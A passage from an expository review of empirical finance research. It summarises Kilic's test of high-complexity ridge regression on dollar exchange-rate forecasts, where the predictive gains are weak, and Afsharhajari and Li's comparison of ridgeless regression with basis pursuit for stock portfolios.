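*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper revised in June 2026, applies the method to the dollar's exchange rates with eight currencies. The benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts no change and so has the null risk. One set of predictors comes from monetary models of exchange rates, and the other from Taylor rules, which describe how central banks set interest rates.

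With 12 months of data, ridge regression on 12,000 random features cut the squared error of ordinary least squares by up to 97%. However, it significantly beat the random walk for only three of the eight currencies with Taylor-rule predictors, and for one with monetary predictors. The average R² across the eight currencies was negative at every penalty and training window. This matches the weak-signal formulas, in which shrinkage removes the error from fitting noise but leaves almost no predictive gain.

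A trading strategy based on the Taylor-rule predictors and 120-month windows reached a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40. After Kilic added an intercept, the strategy's returns were no longer statistically significant. Without it, the slopes had been capturing each currency's average drift. With 12-month windows, the intercept made little difference, which Kilic interprets as evidence of volatility timing, but the portfolio's returns were not significant even without the intercept.

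Kilic also estimates the signal per feature and calculates the penalty it implies, which is 10¹² to 10¹³ times the penalty used for stocks. The exact size means little because the calculation divides by an estimated signal that is indistinguishable from zero. Kilic accepts the theorem but concludes that these data lack its main requirement, a signal of some strength.

### Sparse fits at extreme complexity

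The theorem covers only ridge and ridgeless regression, so it leaves open whether another way of choosing among exact fits would do better. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, compare two ways of choosing on a different problem, building a portfolio of many individual stocks from the firms' characteristics. This is easier than timing the whole market because every month provides thousands of returns. Nagel, too, thinks short training windows may be more informative there.

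Ridgeless regression and basis pursuit both fit 180 months exactly. The ridgeless fit spreads its weights over all the candidate factors, which are portfolios built from random features of the characteristics. Basis pursuit, the lassoless fit, minimizes the sum of absolute weights and needs at most 180 factors. The ridgeless fit did better than basis pursuit when there were fewer candidates, but its performance then levelled off while basis pursuit kept improving. At 432 million candidates (γ = 2.4 million), basis pursuit had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for the ridgeless fit, and a lower pricing error.

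The gap is under 2% and appears only at the far end of the range. Earlier work had stopped at γ = 1,000, where the ridgeless fit was still ahead. Afsharhajari and Li interpret the result as support for starting with many candidate features and keeping few in the final model. Their evidence is consistent with the theorem of Kelly and colleagues, since each method improved or held steady as candidates were added. But it shows that the advice to use the largest possible model doesn't specify how many of its features the forecast should use.
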